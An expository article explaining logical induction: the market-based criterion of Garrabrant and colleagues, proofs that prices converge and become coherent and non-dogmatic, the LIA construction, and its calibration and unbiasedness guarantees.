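A trader who buys one share of an independent sentence every day at 50 cents has spent $500 after 1,000 days. Her net worth is then $500 in the plausible worlds where the sentence is true and −$500 in those where it is false. Both kinds of world stay plausible forever, so her possible losses grow as fast as her possible gains, and she does not exploit the market. The market may keep the price at 50 cents forever, or at any other fixed price strictly between $0 and $1.

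She makes the same trades as the buyer of "1+1=2", and the two have the same plausible net worths for the first 99 days. The only difference is that a proof arrives for one trader's sentence and not for the other's.

### Why traders must be efficient

Suppose the market prices sentences of the form "the Ack(n, n)th digit of pi is a 7" at 10 cents each. Ack is the Ackermann function, which quickly produces numbers too large to write out, and Garrabrant and colleagues use these sentences as examples of claims that are easy to state and very hard to check. A trader with unlimited computing time could calculate each digit, buy the true claims and sell the false ones. If one digit in ten is a 7, she makes 90 cents on a tenth of the claims and 10 cents on the rest, an average of 18 cents per claim. She could keep her risk below a dollar by waiting for the deductive process to settle each claim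 before betting on the next.

She exploits the market, but she is not efficient, so the criterion ignores her.

A computable market cannot satisfy the criterion if it has to withstand every computable trader. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". A trader with enough computing time can run the market's program in advance to find the price. If the price will be below 50 cents, the sentence is true and she buys a share; otherwise it is false and she sells one. Either way she gains at least 50 cents. This is Dawid's adversarial sequence again. The continuity rule does not stop her, because she does not have to react to the price on the day and can write "buy one share" or "sell one share" into her strategy beforehand. A logical inductor can avoid this exploitation only if its prices take too long for any efficient trader to compute in advance.

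Garrabrant and colleagues limit traders to polynomial time because it is mathematically convenient. For example, running one polynomial-time procedure on the output of another still takes polynomial time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), the same group's shorter account, notes that this choice is not crucial to the definition. A stricter limit, such as n² steps, would admit fewer traders, so the market would have to correct fewer kinds of mistake and could run faster.

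### Prices converge

Garrabrant and colleagues derive properties that the criterion does not directly require, such as prices settling down and obeying the laws of probability, by describing a trader who would exploit any market that lacked them. They first prove that the price P_n(A) of every sentence A converges to a limit, P_∞(A), as n grows.

If the price did not converge, then for some price p and margin ε it would fall below p − ε and rise above p + ε infinitely often. A trader could buy a share each time the price was below p − ε and sell it when the price was next above p + ε. If p is 0.50 and ε is 0.10, she buys below 40 cents, sells above 60 cents, and makes at least 20 cents each time. She never risks more than the price of one share, and she doesn't need to know whether the sentence is true.

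This is only a sketch, because the trader jumps from buying nothing to buying a whole share when the price crosses 40 cents, and the definition of a trader does not allow jumps. The full proof replaces the jumps with slopes. Let H be the number of shares she already holds. On each day she buys

(1 − H) · low − H · high

shares. The quantity low is 0 when the price is p − ε/2 or more and rises steadily to 1 as the price falls to p − ε. Similarly, high is 0 up to p + ε/2 and rises to 1 at p + ε.

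The factors 1 − H and H keep the trader's holdings between 0 and 1 share at all times. Without them, a trader who bought a share on every cheap day might buy 10 shares before the price rose, then 100, then 1,000. She would make money on each batch, but her risk would grow without limit. The table follows the trader who uses these factors through some made-up prices, with p = 0.50 and ε = 0.10.

| Day | Price | Trade | Shares held | Cash |
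|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.42 | buys 0.6 | 0.6 | −$0.25 |
| 3 | $0.40 | buys 0.4 | 1.0 | −$0.41 |
| 4 | $0.50 | none | 1.0 | −$0.41 |
| 5 | $0.57 | sells 0.4 | 0.6 | −$0.18 |
| 6 | $0.62 | sells 0.6 | 0.0 | $0.19 |
| 7 | $0.38 | buys 1.0 | 1.0 | −$0.19 |
| 8 | $0.61 | sells 1.0 | 0.0 | $0.42 |

Every share she buys costs at least ε/2 less than p, and every share she sells brings in at least ε/2 more than p. If V is the total number of shares she has bought and sold so far, her cash is therefore at least

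−pH + (ε/2)V.

Since H is at most 1, her cash never falls below −p. If the price keeps swinging, she buys and sells a whole share again and again, so V and her cash both grow without limit. The shares she holds cannot have a negative value, so she becomes arbitrarily rich in every plausible world. She is also efficient, because her strategy for day n takes only a few lines for each earlier day. A logical inductor's prices must therefore converge.

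### Limiting prices obey the laws of probability

The limiting prices are coherent, meaning they form a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the axioms. By a 1964 theorem of the logician Haim Gaifman, to prove this it is enough to check the following conditions for all sentences A and B.

- If the axioms prove A, then P_∞(A) = 1.
- If the axioms refute A, then P_∞(A) = 0.
- If the axioms prove that A and B are not both true, then P_∞(A or B) = P_∞(A) + P_∞(B).

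Garrabrant and colleagues assume here that the deductive process eventually rules out exactly those worlds that contradict the axioms.

Suppose the axioms prove A, but its price converges to 90 cents. From some day on, the price is below 95 cents and A is true in every plausible world. A trader who buys one share a day from then on gains at least 5 cents a day with no risk. If the axioms refute A and its price stays above 5 cents, a trader can profit by selling one share a day.

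Suppose that A and B exclude each other and each has a limiting price of 30 cents, while "A or B" has a limiting price of 50 cents. The trader buys a share of "A or B" and sells a share each of A and B, which brings in about 10 cents. If A or B is true, she receives a dollar for the share she bought and pays a dollar on one of the shares she sold. If both are false, no share pays out. The payouts cancel in every plausible world, so she keeps the 10 cents and repeats the trade the next day. If "A or B" costs too much, she makes the opposite trades. These are ordinary Dutch books, except that the trader has to wait until the deductive process has ruled out the worlds in which she would lose.

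In Garrabrant and colleagues' sketch, these traders wait until the prices have nearly converged, which again sounds like a jump in response to prices. In the full proof, the trader ignores prices. She does nothing until a fixed day s and then makes the same trade every day, so each day's stake is a constant, and therefore continuous, function of prices. We only need a suitable s to exist, and one does because prices converge. The criterion covers every efficient trader, including the one whose program contains that day.

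Coherence in the limit is a modest achievement by itself. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that an algorithm Abram Demski published in 2012 already had this property. They find their criterion appealing mainly for what it requires of prices before proofs are found.

### Independent sentences

A market can keep the price of an independent sentence at 50 cents forever, but it cannot let the price fall to zero. Suppose the price is 50 cents on day 1 and halves every day. A trader who buys one share every day spends less than a dollar in total. After 30 days she holds 30 shares, and her net worth is more than $29 in any world where the sentence is true. Such worlds remain plausible every day because the axioms do not refute the sentence. She exploits the market because her plausible gains have no limit while her losses stay below a dollar.

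The price doesn't have to fall this quickly. If it is 1/n on day n, buying a share every day is too expensive, because the total spent reaches about $7.50 by day 1,025 and grows without limit. In the paper's proof, the trader instead buys one share when the price first falls below 1/2, another when it first falls below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. At a price of 1/n, she buys on days 3, 5, 9, 17 and so on, and spends about 76 cents in all. She has only ten shares by day 1,025, but the number still grows without limit.

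The full proof again makes the trades change gradually with the price instead of abruptly. For each k, the trader buys at most one share in total at prices below 1/2^k, starting with a small fraction and completing the purchase when the price has fallen to half that level. She spends at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or one dollar, in total. A trader who sells shares in the same way exploits any market in which the price of an unprovable sentence approaches 1.

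Garrabrant and colleagues call this property non-dogmatism. Together with coherence, it implies that the limiting price of a sentence is 1 if the axioms prove it, 0 if they refute it, and strictly between 0 and 1 if it is independent of them.

This trader never collects any money, since no proof will ever show that her sentence is true. She profits only in worlds that the axioms don't rule out. The definition still counts this profit, because otherwise a reasoner could become certain of a claim it could never prove. In the 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues give a practical reason to avoid such certainty. A reasoner may later want to adopt an independent sentence as a new assumption and update its other probabilities, and it can't easily do this if it has given the sentence probability zero.

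Non-dogmatism applies only to the limit. Cromwell's rule, proposed by the statistician Dennis Lindley, reserves probabilities 0 and 1 for statements that are logically false or true. A logical inductor may break this rule on any given day by pricing an unproven sentence at exactly 0 or 1, but it cannot do so forever if the sentence is independent.

If the axioms do not refute A, then P_∞(A) is also at least C/2^k, where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints A (in a suitable programming language) and C is a positive constant that is the same for all sentences. The guaranteed minimum price is therefore higher for simpler sentences.

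A theory with infinitely many axioms, such as the standard set theory ZFC, needs a stronger guarantee. If the market gave each axiom a probability of 50 percent, independently of the others, the probability that all of them were true would be zero. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this cannot happen in a logical inductor if a program can list the axioms and they are consistent with each other and with the axioms behind the deductive process. The limiting probability that the first n axioms are all true then stays above a fixed positive number, however large n is.

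Non-dogmatism also limits how confidently a logical inductor can generalise. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and the axioms prove this for each input separately but do not prove the general claim that covers all inputs. The limiting price of each separate claim is 1, but the limiting price of the general claim is below 1. Gaifman had proposed that a good reasoner should become certain of a general claim as she sees all of its instances. Garrabrant and colleagues had to give up this requirement. They cite a proof by Will Sawin and Demski that no computable method can converge to probabilities that satisfy Gaifman's requirement, are non-dogmatic and meet even a very weak form of coherence.

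## Computing the prices: an algorithm that withstands every efficient trader

These results apply to any logical inductor, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one exists by giving a program, LIA, that computes its prices. LIA has three parts. MarketMaker sets prices at which a given trader gains almost nothing, Budgeter limits how much a trader can lose, and TradingFirm combines all the efficient traders into one. Each day, MarketMaker sets prices against TradingFirm's combined strategy.

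### MarketMaker

On day n, MarketMaker receives one trading strategy and the price lists of all earlier days. The strategy gives a formula for the stake in each sentence it trades, with today's prices as the unknowns. If it trades only one sentence, this is the problem defensive forecasting solves by bisection. If it trades several, the stake in one sentence may depend on the price of another, so changing a price to remove one gain for the trader may create another.

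Garrabrant and colleagues therefore adjust all the prices together. For each sentence A, the rule is

new price of A = old price of A + the number of shares of A the trader buys at the old prices,

where a result above 1 becomes 1 and a result below 0 becomes 0. If the trader would buy 0.2 shares of A at 70 cents, the new price is 90 cents, and if she would buy half a share, it is $1. Adding shares to dollars makes no economic sense, and Garrabrant and colleagues remark on how odd it is. But the rule raises the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever she would sell.

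By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous rule from a cube to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. A price list for m sentences is a point in an m-dimensional cube, and the rule is continuous because the trader's stakes are. So the rule leaves at least one price list unchanged. At those prices, one of the following holds for each sentence.

- The trader neither buys nor sells, so she gains nothing.
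- She buys, and the price is already $1, the most a share can pay.
- She sells, and the price is already 0, so she gives the shares away.

She therefore gains nothing in any world, including worlds that contradict the proofs published so far.

These prices can be irrational, but a market's prices must be rational. For example, suppose a trader buys 1 − 2p² shares of a sentence at price p. Her trade is zero only when p = 1/√2 ≈ 0.7071, which is irrational. MarketMaker therefore uses rational prices at which the trader can gain at most 1/2^n dollars on day n. On day 10 the limit is about 0.1 cents. At a price of 0.70 this trader buys 0.02 shares and gains 0.6 cents if the sentence is true, which is over the limit. At 0.707 she gains less than 0.01 cents, which is within it.

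Because the trader's stakes vary continuously with the prices, every price list close enough to the exact solution meets the limit, and some of those lists contain only fractions. MarketMaker tries finite lists of prices that are fractions until one meets the limit. It can check each list in finite time, because the trader's gain depends only on which of the m sentences she trades are true, and there are 2^m combinations. Sentences she does not trade get a price of 0.

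The limits add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. A trader facing prices set against her in this way can never be more than $1 ahead in any world, so she does not exploit the market.

### One trader and two sentences

The trader who compares a sentence A with "not not A" buys q − p shares of A and p − q shares of "not not A", where p is the price of A and q is the price of "not not A". The adjustment rule changes p to p + (q − p) = q, and q to q + (p − q) = p, so it swaps the two prices. It leaves them unchanged only if they are equal, and then she does not trade.

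If we start at 40 and 50 cents and apply the rule repeatedly, the two prices swap at every step and never settle. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a solution exists but doesn't provide a way to find it, so MarketMaker has to search for one.

A small gap between the prices is still acceptable. If the gap is d, the trader gains d² in any world where the two sentences have the same truth value. MarketMaker ignores the rules of logic, so it also limits her gain in worlds where the lower-priced sentence is true and the other is false, and that gain is d(1 + d). The table gives the largest gap that keeps d(1 + d) within the day's limit, and her gain from that gap when the sentences have the same truth value.

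| Day | Limit on gain | Largest gap | Gain if the sentences agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50¢ | 36.6¢ | 13.4¢ |
| 2 | 25¢ | 20.7¢ | 4.3¢ |
| 3 | 12.5¢ | 11.2¢ | 1.3¢ |
| 5 | 3.1¢ | 3.0¢ | 0.09¢ |
| 10 | 0.1¢ | 0.1¢ | 0.0001¢ |

MarketMaker could price the two sentences at 40 and 50 cents on the first three days, but not after that. Even if the gap between the prices were the largest permitted every day, the trader would make less than 20 cents in total from the two sentences agreeing.

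This trader does not determine the price of A. If the search begins with the list that prices everything at 0, it stops there every day, and both prices stay at 0 even if A is a theorem. Suppose a second trader buys 1/64 of a share of A every day, at any price, once the deductive process has published A. The rule then changes p to q + 1/64 (or to 1, if that is smaller) and q to p, so the only prices it leaves unchanged are p = q = 1. The second trader never trades "not not A", and the price of that sentence would have stayed at 0 without the first trader, which raises it to match the price of A.

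The price takes a few days to rise because MarketMaker allows small gains. At price p, the buyer gains (1 − p)/64 dollars when A is true. On day 6 the limit on gains is 1/64 of a dollar, so a price of 0 is still acceptable. The price must be at least 50 cents on day 7 and at least 93 cents on day 10.

### Budgeter

MarketMaker can handle any single trader, so we add up all the efficient traders and treat the sum as one. But if one trader in the sum could lose without limit, its losses could cancel out another's winnings, leaving the sum with no profit. Budgeter prevents this by giving a trader a budget of b dollars, where b is a whole number. Each day it does the following.

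1. It checks the trader's net worth on each earlier day, in every world that was plausible on that day. If the net worth was ever −b or less, Budgeter cancels all her orders from now on.
2. Otherwise, for each world that is plausible today, it adds b to her net worth so far. This is the money she has left in that world. It then works out how much today's order would lose there.
3. It multiplies the whole order by the smallest value, over these worlds, of 1/max(1, loss/money left).

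The factor is 1 if the trader can afford her order in every plausible world. Otherwise it shrinks the order just enough that she can. Her loss depends on today's prices, which MarketMaker has not yet set, so Budgeter writes the factor as a formula in those prices. Trading strategies may use the operation 1/max(1, x), so the shrunken order is still a valid strategy.

Suppose the trader who doubles her purchase after each loss has a budget of $10 and buys at 50 cents. She loses 50 cents, $1, $2 and $4 on the first four claims, so she has $2.50 left. Her fifth order is for 16 shares and could lose $8. Budgeter multiplies it by 2.5/8, which leaves 5 shares. From the next day on, it blocks all her orders, even if the fifth claim turned out to be true, because her original order would have put her $15.50 down in a world that was plausible on day 5. Budgeter blocks every trader in this way after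 the first order it has to shrink.

A trader with budget b therefore never loses more than b dollars in a plausible world. If her plausible net worth would have stayed above −b anyway, Budgeter leaves her trades unchanged. A trader who exploits the market has bounded losses, so she exploits it just as well under a large enough budget.

The deductive process affects the prices only through Budgeter and through traders whose programs use the proofs. MarketMaker doesn't use it. Suppose a trader with a budget of $10 buys one share of A a day at 50 cents. If A is still unsettled after 20 days, she has lost all her money in the plausible worlds where A is false, and Budgeter stops her. If the deductive process publishes A by day 20, those worlds are no longer plausible, and she can keep buying and pushing up the price for as long as she likes.

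### TradingFirm

To combine all the efficient traders, a program first has to list them. There is no general way to tell whether a given program runs in polynomial time, so Garrabrant and colleagues use the standard trick of listing all pairs of a program and a polynomial f. The trader for a pair runs the program on day n for at most f(n) steps. If the program produces a valid trading strategy in that time, the trader submits it. Otherwise, the trader does not trade. Every trader on the list is efficient because the polynomial limits its running time, and every efficient trader is on the list because its program is paired with a polynomial that gives it enough time.

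Trader number k joins the firm on day k. We cannot know in advance how large a budget she needs, so the firm employs a copy of her at every budget: $1, $2, $3 and so on. It multiplies the orders of the copy with budget b by 1/2^(k+b) and adds everything up:

firm's order = Σ_k Σ_b (1/2^(k+b)) × (order of trader k under budget b).

For example, the copy of trader 5 with a budget of $3 has a weight of 1/256, so it can cost the firm at most 3/256 of a dollar, or about 1.2 cents. Together, the copies can lose at most $2, the sum of b/2^(k+b) over all traders k and budgets b.

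The sum has infinitely many terms, but a program can compute it. On day n, only the first n traders have joined. From their formulas, the program can compute a number C larger than any amount these traders could have lost so far. Budgeter changes nothing when the budget is above C, so all copies of trader k with budgets above C place the same order, and their combined weight is 1/2^(k+C).

### Why no efficient trader exploits the market

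Each day, LIA computes the firm's order from the earlier price lists and passes it to MarketMaker, which returns the new prices. One can prove that no efficient trader exploits these prices.

1. MarketMaker keeps the firm's net worth below $1 on every day and in every world.
2. In any plausible world, the copies in the firm can lose at most $2 between them. If one copy contributed $3 or more to the firm, the firm would be worth at least $1. So every copy contributes less than $3.
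3. The copy of trader k with budget b contributes her net worth divided by 2^(k+b), so her net worth is always below 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars.
4. Suppose trader k exploits the market. Missing her first k − 1 days changes her net worth by a limited amount, so she would still exploit it if she started on day k. Her losses have a limit, so for some b, Budgeter leaves all her orders alone. But then her net worth is always below 3 × 2^(k+b), which contradicts the assumption that her plausible gains have no limit.

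Trader 5 with a budget of $3 can never be worth more than $768, but for trader 1,000 with a budget of $1, the bound exceeds 10^301 dollars. For most traders, the bound is too large to be useful in practice.

### How the construction differs from defensive forecasting

Both methods set prices after bettors announce their stakes, combine a list of bettors into a single bettor, and limit how much each bettor can lose. The table compares their other features.

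| | Defensive forecasting | LIA |
|---|---|---|
| Claims priced together | one | every sentence the firm trades that day |
| How the price is found | bisection | search through lists of fractions |
| Value of a bet | known after each round | may differ between plausible worlds forever |
| Bettors | a list the forecaster chooses | every efficient trader |
| Most a bettor can hold | $1 in all | under 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars |

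Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues had already used a fixed-point theorem to price several things at once, in games with more than two outcomes. In those games each bettor has a single sum of money, because the outcome is known after every round. Budgeter, however, has to keep a separate account for a trader in every plausible world and make sure that the trader stays solvent in all of them.

The list of bettors is also broader, since it includes every efficient trader. Unlike a forecaster that always passes Levin's universal test, LIA can still be a program, because it only has to withstand efficient traders, and a slower program can list and run them all.

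### Who had the idea first

In their related-work section, Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge one close predecessor, a 2012 paper by Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock on prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their results as extending that idea to every sentence of a formal language. They also name Solomonoff's theory of induction as a major inspiration.

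"Logical Induction" cites no work by Vovk, Shafer, Takemura, Dawid, Foster or Vohra. It cites Levin for his 1970 work with Zvonkin on complexity and randomness, but not for the 1976 result behind defensive forecasting. In an online discussion about what to call logical induction, one commenter argued that defensive forecasting deserved a mention as a historical precursor.

The commenter has a good case about setting prices, because for a single sentence MarketMaker does what Vovk and colleagues proved possible in 2005. The omission is more noticeable because Garrabrant and colleagues consider the continuity requirement one of the main reasons their method works. The earlier work has no counterpart to their treatment of unsettled claims, which uses plausible worlds and budgets.

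### How slow it is

Garrabrant and colleagues give no running time for LIA, because the running time depends on the order in which the program lists the traders and the candidate prices. It would be very long in any case. If the firm trades 20 sentences, MarketMaker must check about a million combinations of true and false for each candidate price list. There are about 10^40 ways to price 20 sentences in whole cents, and whole cents soon become too coarse.

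Better programming could remove some of this computation, but no logical inductor can run in polynomial time, because efficient traders could then compute its prices in advance and exploit it.

Computing each day's prices faster might also mean that prices take more days to approach their limits. Garrabrant and colleagues leave the exact trade-off open, but they prove that no program can give a general bound on how long this takes. Suppose a program could take any sentence A and any margin ε and compute a day after which the price of A stays above 1 − ε if A is provable. We could then find out whether A is provable by running two searches side by side.

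- One search looks for a proof of A.
- The other looks for a price that breaks the program's promise, meaning a price of 1 − ε or less after the day named for ε.

If A is provable, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If A is not provable, the limiting price of A is below 1 by non-dogmatism, so the second search succeeds for some small ε. One search therefore always ends and gives the right answer. But no program can decide which sentences are provable in a theory such as Peano arithmetic, so the supposed program cannot exist. Someone who sees a price of 97 cents on day 1,000,000 therefore has no general way to compute how much longer to wait before concluding that the sentence has no proof.

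A user also cannot make LIA focus on sentences related to a question she cares about, such as Goldbach's conjecture. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not meant for practical use and call the running time "abysmal".

Garrabrant and colleagues compare LIA to Solomonoff's predictor, which no computer can run but which resembles the ensemble methods common in machine learning. Ensemble methods combine the predictions of many models and give more weight to the more accurate ones. A trader can be simpler than such a model, because it only has to detect one inconsistency in the prices and need not predict anything itself. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest trying a limited subject area, a collection of very fast traders and a standard approximation method for finding nearly stable prices. Nobody had tested this when they wrote.

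### Later versions

*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey written for mathematicians, still presents the 2016 criterion as one answer to the problem of logical uncertainty. Monastic Academy's GitHub repository *Logical induction in Python* implements the algorithm and prioritizes simplicity over efficiency.

The online post *bounded oracle induction* replaces MarketMaker's search with an imaginary device called a bounded reflective oracle. Given a program and a number p, the oracle answers whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, provided that the program runs within a time limit. The program may itself consult the oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, which avoids contradictions in much the same way as continuous stakes do.

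With this oracle, the market can refer to its own probabilities while it computes them. It picks a trader and a budget at random, with long programs and large budgets less likely. The trader outputs a condition on the state of the world, and the market samples from its own probabilities given that condition.

The post shows that these trades are equivalent to buying shares. Suppose the market gives a claim a probability of 25 percent. A trader who spreads one dollar over the worlds where the claim is true, in proportion to the market's probabilities, gets back $4 if it is true and nothing otherwise. She would get the same from buying four shares at 25 cents. Any trade in the original market translates this way if the trader can compute it quickly and cannot lose more than a dollar on it.

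Two of the original theorems rely on traders who may break this limit, and the post leaves open whether other traders could replace them. The post also gives a bound of order l³ + t³l² + lf + f log f on the time limit the oracle must cover on day t, where f is the time allowed to traders and l is the number of yes-or-no facts the market considers. This bound is modest, but the oracle must solve hard problems, including determining whether a logical formula has any solution, a problem with no known efficient method.

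*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) gives an algorithm with an explicit running time, but for a different criterion, which applies to an agent that makes a sequence of decisions. The agent consults a list of hypotheses and tracks each one's wealth. As in TradingFirm, only finitely many are active at any time. If the hypotheses take time of order g(t) at step t, the agent needs time of order g(t)q(t), where q must grow without limit but can grow arbitrarily slowly. The agent can therefore be almost as fast as its hypotheses.

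## Calibration on mathematical claims: what is guaranteed and when

The limiting prices of a logical inductor obey the laws of probability, but anyone who could wait for the limit could also wait for the proofs. Prices are more useful if they are sensible while the claims are still open. Garrabrant and colleagues derive several theorems about these early prices from the logical induction criterion. Their shorter 2017 account lists twelve demands on a good reasoner, including that it be calibrated and that it assign a probability of ten percent to a distant digit of pi being a 7. They designed logical inductors to meet only two of the twelve, that the prices be computable and that no efficient trader exploit them, and the other ten follow from these two.

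The theorems are about sequences of claims. A sequence is efficiently listed if a program can write out its nth claim in time polynomial in n, even if settling that claim takes far longer than n days. Most of the theorems concern the price of claim n on day n, as if one new claim came up each day.

### Theorems priced before anyone proves them

Take again the program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, which the axioms prove for each input separately but not in general. Claim n states that the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2. The deductive process proves claim n by running the program on input n, and we can suppose that it finishes on day 2^n. It then settles claim 20 on day 1,048,576, and claim 100 on a day whose number has 31 digits.

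A theorem called provability induction covers such sequences. If every claim in an efficiently listed sequence is a theorem, the price of claim n on day n tends to 1, and if the axioms refute every claim, it tends to 0. So after some day, every new claim about the program has a price of at least 99 cents as soon as it comes up, even if its proof is still far off.

Suppose instead that the price was 90 cents or less on infinitely many days. A trader could buy one share at such a price, wait for the claim to settle, and repeat. She never has more than one open share, so she never risks more than 90 cents, and every purchase earns her at least 10 cents. Every claim is a theorem, so every share eventually settles. Her gains therefore have no limit, and she exploits the market. Her strategy contains no information about what the program does, but the criterion covers every efficient trader, including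 one who simply trusts this list.

The trader has to detect when a claim settles, and checking a claim against everything published so far may take longer than an efficient trader is allowed. In the full proof, the trader therefore limits the check to n steps on day n. It eventually detects every settlement, though sometimes late.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy trying to verify the formulas that his fellow mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan often produced without rigorous proofs. Once Hardy had verified enough of the formulas, he could trust the next one before he had a proof.

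Provability induction also covers claims further along the sequence than claim n on day n. If a sequence is efficiently listed, so is the sequence of claims 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, so the price of claim n² on day n also tends to 1. A companion theorem, persistence of knowledge, implies that prices do not fall back later, in the sense that the lowest price of claim n on any day from day n onwards also tends to 1.

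Provability induction does not cover the three separate claims that the output on input n is 0, is 1, and is 2, since only one of them is true. But their prices must add up to about a dollar. If they cost 50, 40 and 30 cents, a trader can sell one share of each for $1.20 and will owe exactly $1. The same argument applies to the reasoner who priced two mutually exclusive claims at a dollar each until the program halted. A logical inductor may make that mistake for a while, but on an efficiently listed sequence of such pairs it eventually stops.

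### Calibration and unbiasedness

Most sequences mix true and false claims. For these, Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of calibration that they call recurring calibration in the main text and simple calibration in the appendix.

For an interval of prices, such as 0.75 to 0.85, we give each claim a weight based on its price on the day it comes up. As in defensive forecasting, the weight rises steadily from 0 at the edges of the interval to 1 inside it, so a trader can use it as her stake.

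Suppose that the axioms prove or refute each claim, and that prices keep landing inside the interval, so that the total weight grows without bound. If the weighted share of true claims converges, its limit lies between 0.75 and 0.85. If it does not converge, it still comes arbitrarily close to the interval infinitely often.

A forecaster can fake calibration. Suppose she gave 80 percent to 100 claims and only 70 of them were true. If she also gives 80 percent to 50 claims that she knows are true, then 120 of the 150 are true and her record looks calibrated. Checking only the 50 claims she already knew were true would expose her, because she gave each a probability 20 percentage points too low.

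The stronger theorem, recurring unbiasedness, allows checks of this kind. It uses a divergent weighting, a sequence of weights between 0 and 1 whose sum is infinite. A weight of 1 includes a claim, a weight of 0 excludes it, and a weight in between counts it partially. The sum must be infinite because otherwise the check would effectively stop. For example, if the weights were 1 for the first ten claims and 0 afterwards, a mistake in those ten would remain in the average forever.

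An efficient program must be able to write down the formula for each weight, and the formula may use all the prices so far in the same continuous way as a trader's strategy. The weights can therefore pick out odd-numbered claims, claims that mention a certain program, or claims that cost more than some other claim. With truth_i equal to 1 if claim i is true and 0 if it is false, the average error after n claims is

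Σ w_i (price_i − truth_i) / Σ w_i.

For every such weighting, the theorem guarantees that this average comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, so if it converges, its limit is zero. Recurring calibration is the special case where the weights select claims whose prices fall in a given interval.

### Why the error may keep swinging

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which the average error of a sensible market does not converge. The claims come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All claims in cluster k are true if the Ack(k, k)th digit of pi is even, and false otherwise. Since these digits are too hard to compute, a good reasoner prices every claim at 50 cents. The table shows what happens if the first six clusters are true, false, true, true, false and true. The error is the average price minus the share of true claims.

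| Cluster | Claims in it | Outcome | Share true so far | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | true | 100% | −50¢ |
| 2 | 10 | false | 9.1% | +41¢ |
| 3 | 100 | true | 91.0% | −41¢ |
| 4 | 1,000 | true | 99.1% | −49¢ |
| 5 | 10,000 | false | 9.9% | +40¢ |
| 6 | 100,000 | true | 91.0% | −41¢ |

The average error passes through zero whenever it changes sign. In cluster 5, for example, this happens after 1,091 claims, when exactly half of the claims so far are true. At most other times, the market looks badly calibrated.

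No trader can profit from these swings. The claims in a cluster all turn out the same way, and none settles until long after the market has priced them all, so a trader with a limited budget is in effect betting on one coin toss per cluster, however many claims the cluster contains. Each cluster affects her money about equally, but the latest cluster always makes up at least 90 percent of the claims in the average.

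An alternative test compares each price with the probability of the claim given how the earlier claims turned out. Within a cluster, that probability would be 50 percent for the first claim and 100 or 0 percent for the rest. Garrabrant and colleagues reject this test because a reasoner usually wants the probability of the claim itself. Computing that for claim n would mean combining a conditional probability for each of the 2^(n−1) ways the first n − 1 claims could turn out, and many small errors could add up to a useless answer.

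Recurring unbiasedness holds because a trader can profit from a persistent average error. Suppose that, from some day on, the market's average underpricing over all claims so far always exceeds 2ε. A trader who starts on a later day k can spread a dollar over the claims that follow, buying ε/(1 + k) shares of each, multiplied by the claim's weight. When she has spent the dollar, the average still exceeds 2ε. The claims from before she started can account for at most ε of it, so she earns at least ε on her dollar once all the claims settle. The same holds for any later starting day, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor cannot keep offering such returns.

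This argument fails if the average error swings, because the average may be close to zero on the day the trader's dollar runs out. The argument therefore shows only that the market cannot underprice by a fixed margin forever, and the same reasoning with selling shows that it cannot overprice by a fixed margin forever. Each new claim changes the average less as the total weight grows, so the average error cannot keep jumping from one side of zero to the other without coming close to zero in between.

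### Selling sevens at 15 cents

Suppose shares in claims of the form "this digit of pi is a 7" trade at 15 cents, and sevens come up 10 percent of the time. A seller collects 15 cents a share and pays out a dollar on one share in ten, so she makes 5 cents a share on average.

The digits must be hard to compute. A program can find the nth digit of pi in time polynomial in n, so an efficient trader could know it on day n, and that day's price for a claim about the digit must approach 0 or 1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use the Ack(n, n)th digit. Ack(3, 3) is 61, but Ack(4, 4) is far too large to write out.

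Let's first assume that the seller learns each digit before she makes her next bet, as she would with the weather. If she sold one share of every claim, she would profit in the long run, but her losses along the way would have no guaranteed limit. A run of ten sevens would cost her $8.50. She can limit her losses by starting with $1 and always selling a fixed number of shares for every dollar she has. The table shows what happens to her dollar if exactly a tenth of the digits are sevens. The order of the digits doesn't matter, because each one multiplies her money by a factor that depends only on whether it is a seven.

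| Shares sold per dollar | Factor if not a 7 | Factor if a 7 | After 100 claims | After 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.015 | 0.915 | $1.57 | $92 |
| 0.4 | 1.06 | 0.66 | $2.97 | about $54,000 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.15 | $0.002 | almost nothing |

All three sellers make 5 cents a share on average, but the third loses nearly everything because she loses 85 percent of her money on each seven. The first two can never lose more than their original dollar, whatever the digits are, and their money grows without limit if sevens stay near 10 percent, so they exploit the market. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this kind of betting with the Kelly strategy, which bets the fraction of money that makes it grow fastest, here about 0.39 shares per dollar.

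"Logical Induction" uses such a trader to prove a theorem called unbiasedness from feedback. The theorem applies when only claims on a schedule of days get weight, and an efficient program can determine by the next scheduled day whether each of these claims is true. The average error then converges to zero.

In the proof, the trader buys shares on one scheduled day and sells them on the next, without having to wait for the deductive process to publish anything. By then, an efficient program can tell whether the claim is true, so it can list whichever of the claim and its denial is a theorem. By provability induction, the market's price for the claim is then close to 1 or 0, and the trader can sell at that price.

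She bets a small fraction ε of her wealth each time, multiplied by the weight. If N is the total weight so far and e is the average amount by which the market has underpriced the claims, the proof shows that

ln(wealth) ≥ εN(e − 2ε) − C,

where C is a constant. With e = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the right side is 0.0003N − C, which eventually exceeds any number.

The trader's wealth depends on the average error at every point in the sequence, not just at the end of a budget. If the average error returned to 5 cents infinitely often, she would be richer each time, and her losses would never exceed a dollar. So the average error must converge.

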